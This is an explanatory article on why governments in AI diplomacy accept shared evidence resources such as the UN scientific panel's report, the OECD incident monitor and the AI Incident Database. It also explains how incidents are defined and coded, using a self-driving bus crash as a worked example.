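# Why reference databases and shared evidence resources gain traction in AI diplomacy

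## What shared evidence resources are and where AI diplomacy uses them

A shared evidence resource is a database, catalogue or report that people on different sides of a policy dispute can all use. Well-known examples in artificial intelligence (AI) include the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies; the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT); the International AI Safety Report; and the reports of a scientific panel that the United Nations created in 2025. Governments pay for some of this work and receive its findings, even though they agree on few common rules for AI.

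The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presented its first report to governments in Geneva on 6 July 2026, at the opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups. The panel's co-chairs are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. Bengio told delegates that the report made no specific policy recommendations and that "this will be your role to play", according to *Setting the Scene*, the United Nations' machine transcript of the session. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) explains that the co-chairs deliberately held back because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence.

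In its notice of the meeting, the United Nations (2026) described the Global Dialogue as a place to discuss international cooperation and share best practices. The delegates were not there to adopt rules. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired it, said the objective was "not to eliminate differences, but to better understand them". The two-day meeting ended with a summary by the co-chairs. Military AI was off the agenda because the General Assembly had limited both the panel and the Global Dialogue to the non-military domain.

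Delegates at the Dialogue had different priorities, though all had the same report on their chairs. CADE counted delegations from 163 countries in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. In the consultations beforehand, according to Tanner and colleagues, governments' top priority was capacity-building (help for countries that lack computing power, data and skills), while most other groups put safety first. At the Dialogue, the American speaker stressed adoption and economic growth, while the European Union's speaker stressed the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline.

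### Three kinds of resource

An **incident database** collects records of events in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. A typical record might describe the robocalls that used a cloned voice of a sitting head of state to tell people not to vote in a primary election. The OECD distinguishes AI incidents, events in which an AI system led to harm, from AI hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm.

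A **risk repository** is a catalogue of possible harms from AI. Its makers gather the harms from published sources and sort them into a taxonomy, a fixed set of categories. A risk that researchers have written about, such as AI helping someone to build a biological weapon, can go into the catalogue whether or not it has ever happened.

A **scientific assessment** is a report for governments in which appointed experts judge what existing research shows, whereas a database only records the findings. The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), for example, compares two findings about AI's effect on jobs. Employment fell by roughly 15% in relative terms among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data showed near-zero effects on employment, hours and wages. The panel concluded that current research does not allow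 a clear answer about the labour market, and that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions.

### From an event to a negotiation

In principle, these resources form a chain. One group records events, and another sorts them, along with harms that have not happened yet, into a list of risks. Experts then judge how strong the evidence is for each risk, and governments receive the result when they meet to discuss what to do.

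The UN scientific panel's 386 references include the resources earlier in the chain. The panel cites the OECD's incident monitor and the MIT repository when discussing how to track AI systems after their release. It cites a second MIT resource, a database of measures for reducing AI risks, to support its statement that more than 40 types of governance instrument exist. It also draws on another assessment, the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. The ideas it takes from that report include the evidence dilemma, in which acting early means acting on weak evidence, while waiting for strong evidence may mean acting too late.

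The first links are rather loose, though. Where the panel names the OECD and MIT resources, it mentions them only as examples of existing monitoring and uses no counts or cases from them. Its most specific recommendation is to follow the practice of other high-risk industries, which also keep such databases. The three kinds of resource are easy to define, but the people who use them still mix them up. The panel calls both resources "incident databases", for example, although MIT's is best known as a catalogue of risks (the entry in the reference list reads "AI Risk Repository / Incident Tracker").

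Diplomats also learn about individual events from sources other than incident databases. Ressa told the Geneva audience about a 14-year-old boy who died in 2024 after months of conversation with a chatbot, and whose mother later testified before the US Congress. The panel's sources on such harms include Senate testimony and press reports of lawsuits. For deepfakes of public figures, the panel used a security company's count of 82 cases in 38 countries over one year. Incident databases therefore compete with courts, journalists and private firms in recording what went wrong. A database can add a consistent way of recording events across many countries, if its makers manage to keep it consistent.

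Diplomacy and law also feed back into the evidence. The panel has committed to considering the outcomes of the Global Dialogue and is ready to accept new tasks from UN member states. European Union law will require companies that sell high-risk AI systems there to report serious incidents, which would create official records of events that outsiders now learn about mostly by chance.

### Declarations, pledges, laws and treaties

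None of these resources is binding. Governments that want to act on evidence can choose from several instruments, and journalists often call all of them "agreements".

A **declaration** is a text in which governments jointly state their views or intentions. It has no legal force, and a government that ignores it risks little more than embarrassment. One example is Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on securing the supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Tanner and colleagues describe it as nonbinding and count 24 signatories after a summit in June 2026.

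A **voluntary pledge** is a promise by a company or government about its own conduct. In Geneva, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a child safety pledge under which companies would test any system a child can reach, keep their AI from generating sexual images of children, and connect a child in distress to human help. Pledges can be more specific than many declarations, but a company that breaks one has usually broken no law. Similarly, under the June 2026 US executive order on frontier AI, developers can choose to give the federal government up to 30 days of access to a model before release, and the order explicitly imposes no licensing requirement.

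A **domestic law** binds people and companies within one jurisdiction, and regulators and courts enforce it. The European Union counts as one jurisdiction here, so its AI Act is a domestic law. A legislature that makes a law can also change it. In 2026, for example, the EU postponed the act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months.

A **treaty** is an agreement between states under international law. It binds only the states that join it, normally by signing and then ratifying it. A binding commitment is an obligation that a state owes to the other parties and cannot drop simply because a new government dislikes it.

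All of this already exists for AI. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, list four instruments that they think the panel should have built on. The EU AI Act and China's binding rules on algorithms and generative AI are domestic law in the sense above. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states. The fourth instrument is the 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI by UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. It sets out what states should do but does not bind them.

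Much of the UN's work on AI is based on General Assembly resolutions. The Assembly can use them to create UN bodies and set their terms of reference, as it did for the panel and the Global Dialogue, but it cannot ordinarily use them to impose duties on states. The Global Digital Compact, the 2024 text in which member states committed to setting up both bodies, is a political commitment, not a treaty.

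### The summits and the UN process

Since 2023, AI diplomacy has taken place mainly at summits to which a host government invites others, and at the United Nations, where all 193 member states have a seat.

| Year | Summits | United Nations |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | November: AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, United Kingdom | The Secretary-General sets up a High-level Advisory Body on AI |
| 2024 | May: AI Seoul Summit, South Korea | September: the General Assembly adopts the Global Digital Compact |
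| 2025 | February: AI Action Summit, Paris | August: the General Assembly creates the panel and the Global Dialogue in resolution 79/325 |
| 2026 | February: AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | February: the General Assembly appoints the panel's 40 members; 1 July: the panel releases its report; 6–7 July: first Global Dialogue, Geneva |

The summits' names changed from "safety" to "action" and then "impact" as the hosts changed. The UN's steps followed more directly from one another. IISD's *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance* (2025) traces both the panel and the Global Dialogue to the advisory body's recommendations, which went into the Global Digital Compact and then into the resolution.

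Each track has its own scientific assessment. The International AI Safety Report grew out of the Bletchley summit, and the UN scientific panel reports to the Global Dialogue. Part of the case for a second track is that many countries are left out of existing discussions. The UN scientific panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. It calls the summits and similar venues useful but "thematic, partial and ad hoc". Other venues keep appearing. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier.

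The second Global Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, possibly on the 3rd and 4th, and the panel's first comprehensive report is due the same year. Participants in an expert discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues pointed out that the panel has a three-year remit, while the Global Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more. Unless the General Assembly extends the Dialogue's mandate, the panel could be writing annual reports with no Global Dialogue to present them to.

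### In what sense such a resource is neutral

"Neutral" can mean making no recommendations. The UN scientific panel calls this "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", meaning that an assessment informs decisions without telling governments which ones to take. *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*, from the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC), states that the panel will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy.

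The panel mostly keeps to this, but not everywhere. In its chapter on information and democracy, it writes that "the most urgent governance shift required is from content moderation to system architecture", which a regulator could easily read as advice. It also describes a UN-based platform as a promising place for talks between AI developers, governments and scientists, a view that favors the panel's own institution. At the podium, Bengio went further. Giving what he said was his own opinion, he called the present path "seriously dangerous" and said that member states needed to wake up.

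Neutrality can also mean taking orders from nobody. The panel's members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government. Tucker and colleagues do not think this is enough. The panel names its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions of their funding, and it has published no declarations of its members' interests. They add that none of this is evidence of capture. They are not hostile to the idea of a panel, since Dignum sat on the advisory body that proposed it.

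When states negotiated the panel, they disagreed over how independent it should be from governments. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, the bloc of developing countries wanted governments to have some say in guiding the panel and a larger role in nominating experts. The countries of the global North fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. An independent panel therefore looks neutral to the global North, while developing countries see it as a concession.

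The choice of what to include is also disputed. Tucker and colleagues object that the panel gives frontier AI and catastrophic risk more room than the everyday harms of systems already in use, without explaining how it ranked them. They also point out that the panel warns against relying on AI companies to test their own products, yet draws many of its claims about AI capabilities from those companies or from groups close to them. That complaint is fair, but this reliance is hard to avoid entirely because most of the evidence on some of the newest models comes from their developers.

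The disagreement about consensus is harder to settle. Ressa told the delegates that the report contains the minimum on which all 40 members agree, "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". This is useful to diplomats because a finding accepted by 40 people from every region is difficult to dismiss as one country's view. Tucker and colleagues argue that the panel smoothed over scientific disagreements, although its mandate is to document them as well as agreement. The panel does list questions that it cannot yet answer with confidence, including how AI affects jobs and whether governance instruments work in practice, but the list does not show how the panel's own members divided over them.

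## Why governments accept shared evidence more readily than shared rules

The General Assembly created the UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. Although the United States later opposed the panel, governments probably agreed to create the two bodies more easily than they would agree on a rule about what AI companies may build.

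In June 2026, Ressa and Bengio briefed the General Assembly on the report they were about to publish. The machine transcript, the UN's *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), contains statements from about 35 delegations. None of them opposed the panel, but they had quite different reasons for wanting it.

### A report obliges nobody

The other parties to a treaty can complain if a state neglects its duties, but a state can receive a report and ignore it. Accepting the report therefore commits a government to little, while refusing it can make the government look hostile to science.

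Several governments seemed to want a panel that would not prescribe policy. At the UN briefing, India's delegate said that it should avoid becoming "a forum for political negotiation or policy prescription", and Bengio told the meeting that the panel completely agreed. Switzerland's delegate said that drafting political recommendations was not the panel's role. Saudi Arabia's delegate, speaking for the Arab Group, began a list of principles with each state's sovereign right to develop its own AI policies. *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026) summarizes a meeting held that February by the UN Foundation, a charity that supports the UN. It reports that diplomats and experts expected the panel to be useful for clarifying risks and trade-offs, not for prescribing policy.

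However, many governments asked for more. Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China (G77), a bloc of 134 developing countries, asked whether the report would include "concrete and actionable recommendations". China's own delegate hoped the recommendations would be "practical, effective, and actionable". Kenya's delegate also looked forward to recommendations, and the Philippines' delegate wanted some written specifically for developing countries. These requests suggest that the panel's inability to tell anyone what to do was not the only reason governments liked it.

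The requests are less strange given their content. The G77 asked about finance, technology transfer, and the barriers that intellectual property creates. Recommendations on those subjects would mostly put pressure on rich countries and their companies, which makes them easier for G77 countries to welcome. Feelings about recommendations are mixed, however. India's delegate endorsed the G77 statement, including its request for recommendations, but argued against policy prescription a few sentences later.

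A few leaders wanted rules. In the United Nations transcript of the Geneva opening, Luxembourg's prime minister, Luc Frieden, said that states must be prepared to establish binding international rules where voluntary principles fall short. Eswatini's prime minister, Russell Dlamini, said that voluntary principles "are not enough" and asked for auditable rules. Neither country is home to a leading AI developer, so binding rules would probably be less of a burden for them than for the United States or China.

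Governments also seem to expect the panel's report to have consequences for them even without legal force, because other people will quote it at them. India's delegate described the panel's terms of reference as "a carefully negotiated balance", and governments do not usually bargain hard over something that cannot affect them. The lack of legal force therefore explains why nobody blocked the panel, but not why so many governments were keen on it.

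### Most governments cannot test the systems themselves

Testing a frontier model, one of the most capable AI systems of its time, takes computing power, specialist staff and usually the developer's cooperation. Few governments have all of these. At the UN briefing, Uganda's delegate said developing countries lack the basic scientific infrastructure "needed to evaluate advanced AI systems" and asked the panel to level the "information playing field". Morocco's delegate pointed out that governments had so far learned about AI from the companies that make it. Nepal's delegate said the country's farmers, students and small businesses increasingly use systems that no international mechanism has assessed. A shared assessment appeals to such governments because one group of experts can review the evidence for all of them.

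Chinese academics made a similar argument for the panel. Fudan University's analysis, *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), says that a UN assessment can reduce information asymmetry, where one party to a discussion knows much more than another. It says this matters most for countries short of computing power, data and trained people.

In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on knowledge and power, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) offered a general theory of why governments turn to experts. He argued that states try to reduce uncertainty as well as pursue wealth and power. Scholars of international relations often assume that states know what they want, but officials who do not understand a technical problem may not know where their country's interests lie, so they ask people who do understand it. They need someone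 to explain how a process works and what would probably follow from each course of action, which raw data alone will not do much to show them.

Haas called the networks that supply this advice **epistemic communities**. Their members are professionals with recognised expertise who share four things:

- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes the problem
- standards for judging whether a claim is valid
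- a common policy enterprise, meaning a set of practices that they apply to the problem because they think people will be better off

In his account, uncertainty leads governments to seek advice from experts, who then interpret the problem. Some of these experts gain positions in ministries and international secretariats, where their view of the problem can outlast the circumstances that first made governments listen. Experts in one country may persuade their own government, which then influences others, so states can come to coordinate their policies even if the balance of power between them has not changed.

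The statements by Uganda's and Morocco's delegates clearly reflect the demand that Haas described, but the UN scientific panel does not fit his definition of an epistemic community well. Ressa told the General Assembly that the panel has 40 members from 33 countries, including physicists, philosophers, doctors and lawyers, who did not really know each other when they started. They may become an epistemic community, but they did not begin as one with a shared policy project. They have also agreed not to prescribe policies, whereas the communities Haas had in mind often proposed specific ones. His theory is therefore better at explaining why governments wanted the panel than at predicting that it will change what they do.

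Haas also thought that power limits what experts can achieve. He cited G. John Ikenberry's study of the economists who helped design the British-American economic settlement after the Second World War, which suggested that expert agreement was possible only in areas away from the main political fights. AI is hardly such an area today. Evidence on the theory is also more limited than its fame suggests. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most later research had focused narrowly on groups of scientists and single cases, which makes it hard to tell how often governments listen to such groups.

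If a lack of testing capacity explains the enthusiasm, governments that can test models should care less about the panel. The United States fits this reasonably well. Tanner and colleagues report that an American government centre has agreements to evaluate models from five leading developers, and that the country took part in the Geneva meeting only at working level. The United Kingdom is an exception, because its delegate warmly supported the panel in June even though the country has its own AI Security Institute.

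A report also cannot give Uganda the ability to test anything. It passes on the findings of others, most of whom work in a few rich places. One speaker in Geneva said that "concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence", according to a UN transcript, meaning that whoever has the most computing power has more influence over which risks people measure and in which languages they test. The panel's members admit the problem. Loreto Bravo, who presented the economic findings in Geneva, said that the research covers mainly advanced economies, large firms, formal jobs and English-speaking settings. A government whose citizens mostly work informally will learn largely about other countries' workers from this research.

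### Common terms make later talks cheaper

If two governments want to require companies to report AI incidents to each other's regulators, they first have to agree on what an incident is, how serious it must be to report, and who should judge. They can skip part of this argument if they already use the same definition. Agreeing on a definition may also be easier early on, before anyone knows which companies it will affect.

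Diplomats have noticed that AI lacks such terms. Participants in the UN Foundation meeting identified a major gap in the absence of shared definitions of "harm", safety thresholds and evaluation methods. Guterres argued in Geneva that incompatible national rules raise costs and protect no one, and he asked for common methods to evaluate and verify risks. In its submission to the consultations, the OECD (2026) presented its data on AI incidents, investment, research and jobs as a way for policymakers to reach a shared understanding of trends before they set priorities.

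There are early signs that shared reports have this effect. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July 2026 discussion whose participants thought that different forums were converging on the same AI risks, partly because the International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel's report cover many of the same issues. For example, both cover labour market disruption, biological risks, cyberattacks and deepfake harassment. This evidence is encouraging but rather weak, because governments can put the same items on their agendas and still mean different things by "safe".

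Shared definitions can save negotiators work only if negotiations eventually take place, and there are currently no UN talks on a general AI treaty.

Definitions are harder to agree on the closer they come to rules. The Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a civil society submission to the consultations, asked for agreed definitions of "AI red lines", meaning uses of AI that governments should treat as unacceptable. Defining a red line is close to agreeing to a ban, so governments that would happily define an "incident" may resist it. Some were wary of uniformity in general. The Arab Group wanted ethical frameworks to take account of each state's cultural and national values, and Dlamini warned in Geneva that responsible AI should not push humanity towards "one homogeneous coalescence".

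### Hosts and funders gain influence

Some governments go further and fund or host a shared resource, partly because knowledge brings influence. Haas called control over knowledge and information an important dimension of power. A government that hosts a database or an assessment can help choose its staff and questions. It also gets regular visits from foreign officials and a reputation for being helpful.

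China has been promoting shared evidence on AI. According to Tanner and colleagues, a Chinese research academy used a UN-affiliated summit in July 2026 to launch an initiative inviting organisations worldwide to pool their methods and benchmarks (standard tests) for evaluating AI models. Later that month, China's economic planning agency released a collection of successful AI applications from more than 20 countries. China also wants the World AI Cooperation Organization to be based in Shanghai. At the General Assembly, its delegate asked that the panel's report identify best practices in international cooperation and said that the world did not want "an AI Iron curtain". A Chinese collection of cases and a Chinese-hosted organisation would be well placed to supply those practices.

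The Fudan University analysis notes that developed countries and a few foundations still fund many of the international mechanisms aimed at the global South, including the UN scientific panel. It argues that this support should bring shared capacity and ownership, not just the donors' agendas. It also highlights the panel's two Chinese members and the attention the panel's report gives to the Chinese open models Qwen and DeepSeek. Other countries also enjoy the prestige of having members on the panel. At the UN briefing, the delegates of Poland, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates all drew attention to their own nationals on it.

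International organisations have a similar incentive. If negotiators get used to the OECD's incident data, it becomes harder to hold a serious discussion without the OECD, most of whose members are rich countries.

This explanation applies only to the few governments and organisations that supply shared evidence, and most of the 163 countries that sent delegations to Geneva fund nothing. It is also hard to show that donors get what they supposedly pay for. Even Tucker and colleagues, who criticised the panel's funding, did not accuse any donor of shaping a finding. A host that visibly steered the results would probably lose the trust that made hosting worthwhile.

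### Studying a problem can postpone action on it

A government under pressure to act can support a study instead. Doing so shows concern, requires little of the government, and gives it a reason to wait. Critics of the AI industry argue that demands for more evidence have delayed regulation in this way. A wish to delay is hard to establish from speeches because delegates are unlikely to admit it.

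The European Union's statement in Geneva, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), hints at this preference. In it, European Commission official Roberto Viola complained that the political debate on AI was outpacing the empirical one. He said governments were making decisions, or not making them, because of projections, advocacy and competitive pressure, and that only rigorous, peer-reviewed and internationally validated evidence is a solid basis for policy. Anyone who followed that standard strictly would wait a long time. Bengio had told the General Assembly in June that such studies take months or years, while companies release new systems without waiting for them.

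The EU passed its AI Act before the panel existed, and Viola defended those rules in the same speech, so the EU is a poor example of a government using research as an excuse not to regulate. It probably wants shared evidence partly because it has already legislated and would like others to see the same risks. Morocco's delegate said that more than 80 countries were creating national rules for AI, so governments can study AI and regulate it at the same time.

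Some delegates seemed alert to the danger. The South Korean delegate asked for governance driven by evidence, not fear, but said governments should not wait for harm to occur. The French delegate urged the panel not to be afraid to sound the alarm. In Geneva, Ressa asked ministers not to wait for certainty "that will not arrive in time to matter".

However, officials can delay in good faith. If a new assessment comes out every year, they can always find a sensible reason to wait for the next one. The standards that participants set for the Global Dialogue make this easier. Viola said its success would depend on the clarity it brought and on participants' willingness to keep working together, and a meeting can achieve both every year without deciding anything.

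### Credible, relevant and legitimate

Governments may accept a report and then not use it. In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), David Cash and colleagues examined how institutions can turn scientific knowledge into action. They concluded that such efforts are more likely to work when they together increase users' sense that the knowledge is credible (scientifically sound), salient (relevant to the questions users have) and legitimate (produced by people who treated the different parties fairly).

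A related working paper by Cash, Clark, Alcock and colleagues draws on research about US water management, North Atlantic fisheries, international agricultural research, and forecasts of El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific that disrupts weather. They found that different audiences judge the three qualities differently. They also described trade-offs, in which improving one quality damages another, and minimum levels a resource needs to reach on all three. None of these cases concerns AI, but the requests governments made in 2026 show the same trade-offs.

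In June, the EU's delegate told the panel that AI was changing faster than annual reports could follow and asked for quicker assessments between them. In July, Viola asked for peer-reviewed, internationally validated evidence. The panel can hardly provide both for the same question. A quick brief on a new model will rest on a handful of tests, many of them run by the developer. A careful review will be more reliable, but companies may have replaced the models it covers by the time it appears.

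Recommendations on finance and technology transfer would make the panel's reports more useful to much of the G77. They would also exceed the mandate that India's delegate asked the panel to follow strictly, and donor countries could reasonably complain that nobody had agreed to this. Leaving recommendations out keeps the panel acceptable to more governments, but governments with few experts of their own then have to work out what the findings mean for them.

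The panel's broad membership helps its findings win acceptance, but it can also make them less relevant. Ressa told the General Assembly that when 40 scientists have to agree, "you build toward the center", and the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. A minister who wants to know about an unlikely but disastrous risk may find only the part of it that everyone on the panel could accept. Giving governments more control over the panel, as some developing countries wanted, would have made it look fairer to them but less scientific to others.

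The three qualities do not always conflict. Uganda's delegate asked how the panel would use African data and expertise, and Indonesia's delegate asked it to work with researchers in the global South and add regional case studies. If the panel did this well, its findings would be more relevant to both countries and more credible there, because they would no longer rely on research done elsewhere. The main obstacles are money and time. The panel's members had about six weeks to write their first report.

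### What governments asked for in the consultations

The United Nations held six months of consultations before the Geneva meeting and received more than 1,500 written submissions from governments, companies, researchers and civil society. IT-Online, which carried the UN's launch announcement, reported that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked high.

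This does not mean that governments are indifferent to safety. The questionnaire, which the OECD submission reproduces, let respondents select up to four themes for urgent action, so a government could choose both safety and capacity-building. Developing countries make up more than two-thirds of the UN's members, which probably moved capacity-building up the governments' list. The UN presented continuing the process after July as a point of consensus, but only about a third of submissions (more than 500) asked for it.

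The ranking complicates the idea that governments mainly want knowledge. The G77 uses "capacity-building" to mean universities, regulators, computing infrastructure and the money to pay for them, and a scientific report supplies very little of that. The co-chairs' summary of the Global Dialogue, UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, picks up the G77's point and notes an emerging agreement that countries need to build capacity and not just gain access to AI.

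The panel's report gave governments arguments for things they already wanted. In Geneva, Uruguay's Gabriela González, speaking for the G77, told the United Nations meeting that the report confirmed many of the concerns developing countries had raised all along. She pointed to its findings on how few countries have the computing power, data and expertise for AI, then called for financing and technology transfer. The EU's delegate treated the same report as a factual baseline and spoke of avoiding "a race to the bottom" on safety. The report's usefulness to both sides helps explain why it was so easy to accept, but it is also a reason to be cautious about what that acceptance shows.

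Sharing tools for assessing risk and data from safety tests fits both lists of priorities. Zambia's ambassador, speaking for a group of countries that promotes cooperation on AI capacity-building, asked the Global Dialogue to help governments do this. The United Kingdom's delegate had made a similar request in June and wanted capacity-building to focus on scientific expertise, evaluation methods and shared tools "rather than infrastructure alone". Sharing these resources would also be cheaper for the United Kingdom than paying for other countries' data centres, and it would be a first step for a country like Uganda towards doing its own checks on a model instead of reading about the results.

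## Incident databases: how AI harms are recorded, coded and counted

Governments can use two large public databases to learn how AI has gone wrong in other countries. Human editors run the AI Incident Database for the Responsible AI Collaborative, an American non-profit. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to sort news from around the world every day.

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), he recalls that companies were repeating the same mistakes because nobody had built a shared record of what had gone wrong. Aviation had such records, and he wanted the same for AI.

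### From a news report to an entry

On 9 November 2026, the first day of a trial bus service in the Japanese city of Toyooka, a self-driving bus with six passengers detected a large oncoming vehicle, swerved left to avoid it and hit a stone wall. Nobody was hurt. The city posted a notice with the time, the place and the number of people aboard, and suspended the service until it could find the cause.

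Within days the crash was listed as Incident 1825 in the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a report, and an editor decides whether it describes a harm or near harm involving AI and whether the database already includes the event. Editors give each new event a number and a title, and file later reports about it under the same number. They put "reportedly" or "allegedly" in most titles but left both words out of this one, presumably because the city itself had announced the crash.

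A news story about the same crash would take a different route into the OECD monitor. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes these steps:

1. Event Registry, a news-tracking service, processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The monitor takes the events with AI-related tags, such as "self-driving car".
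2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
3. The models then label each article separately, and the most common label wins. If two of three articles describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard.
4. Another model writes the title, the summary and details such as country and type of harm, using three articles from different news outlets.
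5. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether any of them covers the same event.

About 1,000 AI events go into this process each day. The OECD gives two averages for the number of incidents and hazards that come out, 10 and 30 a day. The monitor adds new articles to an entry for only four days, and later articles are likely to become a separate event. If Toyooka explains its crash a month afterwards, the monitor will probably not link the explanation to the crash, but a human editor can add it to Incident 1825 at any time.

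The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* publishes a machine-written reason for each label, which makes its mistakes easy to find. In mid-November 2026, it labelled a 12-hour outage of Microsoft's Copilot, Outlook and Teams as an AI incident, although Microsoft denied that AI had caused it. It filed a television presenter's frightening ride in a Tesla Cybercab under physical injury, but the entry describes only fear and danger. In July, it had labelled a claim about job losses as an incident while noting that the claim was anonymous and unverified. The OECD warns users that it does not check the articles and that the entries are not its official views. This disclaimer probably makes the monitor easier for member governments to accept, since an embarrassing entry is not an accusation by the OECD.

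### What counts as an incident

The monitor's labels follow definitions that the OECD published in May 2024. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms:

- injury or other harm to people's health, including their mental health
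- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms, so a near miss counts as a hazard. A serious incident involves a death, serious harm to health, or similarly grave harm of the other kinds. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its ability to cope.

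These definitions are broad. Financial losses count as harm to property, and misinformation can count as a breach of rights. Training a model on copyrighted work can be an incident before anyone has used the model. The hazard category is broader still. The monitor's hazards include a US Federal Reserve survey in which market participants named AI as a leading financial risk, and an Indian grant for an AI-equipped intelligence satellite.

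Officials from several member countries commented on the drafts, and an OECD committee approved the text in March 2024. It leaves each jurisdiction to decide which incidents to deal with and how bad an incident must be to count as serious. This flexibility surely helped the definitions win approval, but it also means two countries can adopt the same wording and still disagree about which events their companies should report.

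### The common reporting framework

In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) turned the definitions into a standard reporting form. They collected 88 possible criteria from the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor, an OECD scheme for classifying AI systems and an OECD portal for product recalls. They kept the 10 criteria that appeared in at least three of these sources and added 19 to fill gaps.

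Only seven of the resulting 29 criteria are mandatory. The person reporting must give a title, a description, supporting material and information about themselves, and state how the AI system relates to the incident, how severe the incident was and what type of harm it caused. The date, the country, the name of the system and the company behind it are all optional. This makes a report easier to file, but a foreign regulator could receive a valid report and not know which product to examine.

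Governments are free to use the form, change it or ignore it. Perset and colleagues designed it to complement national reporting rules and suggested that countries could make more of the criteria mandatory. The OECD also plans to let people use the form to submit incidents to the monitor, but was still developing that process in late 2026.

The Toyooka crash could be coded as follows, with asterisks for the mandatory criteria.

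| Criterion | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title* | Self-driving bus hits stone wall during passenger trial |
| Description* | Bus detected a large oncoming vehicle, swerved left and struck a roadside wall |
| Supporting material* | Notice from the city of Toyooka |
| Submitter* | Outside researcher with partial knowledge of the incident |
| Link to the AI system* | Direct cause (provisional) |
| Severity* | Incident (provisional) |
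| Harm type* | Economic/property |
| Date and country | 9 November 2026, Japan |
| System and developer | ROii bus, Autonomous a2z |
| Amount of harm | No injuries; cost of any damage unknown |
| Affected stakeholders | Consumers (the passengers), government (the city) |
| Industry | Transport |
| Breadth of deployment | Pilot project |
| Task of the AI system | Object detection, planning |
| Autonomy | Medium: the bus drove itself with a safety officer aboard |
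| Action taken | Ceasing: the city suspended the service |

Even this simple crash is hard to code because the city's notice gives no details of damage. The collision probably damaged the bus or the stone wall, which would make it an incident because property was harmed. If neither was damaged, it was a near miss and therefore a hazard. The AI Incident Database avoids this problem because it accepts both harms and near harms.

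The link to the AI system is also debatable. "Direct cause" means that a malfunction or wrong output was the main reason for the event. But hitting the wall may have been sensible, since it is often better than hitting a large vehicle head-on. Someone who thought so could choose "contributing factor" instead. Any count of crashes caused by AI depends on many such small judgements.

The form also has to cover deliberate abuse. OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* describes a woman who lost 830,000 euros to scammers who used deepfakes to pose as the actor Brad Pitt. The link between the AI and the harm is intentional misuse, the harm is economic and probably psychological, and the AI may have worked as its makers intended. The scam and the bus crash each add one to a total, although the crash is relevant to transport regulators and the scam to banks.

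### Size, money and reach

The highest incident number on the AI Incident Database's front page in mid-November 2026 was 1828, which is close to the total number of incidents. The database held 6,173 reports in May (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*), or roughly four for each incident. The OECD monitor listed about 19,027 incidents and hazards in November. Its figure is about ten times larger partly because it includes hazards and because software can process far more news than a few editors can.

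The AI Incident Database relies on donations, grants and sponsors. McGregor (2026), in *Funding the AIID*, describes a tight budget and hosting costs that jumped in December 2025, after visitors transferred enough data in one month to download the whole database nearly 80,000 times. He hopes to raise steady funding from firms that sell AI compliance and risk services, and offers these sponsors early access to data and "direct input into the development of the database". Such firms benefit when AI looks dangerous, so the arrangement creates a conflict of interest, though nothing suggests it has influenced any entry.

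The OECD monitor is more secure because it belongs to an organisation that governments fund. It is also supported by the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and runs on Microsoft's cloud. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, published in 2024 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, criticised incident databases' reliance on volunteers and inconsistent donations, and called for a policy to regulate how incident data is collected and shared. Little has changed for the AI Incident Database since then, even though the OECD used it as one of the models for its own framework.

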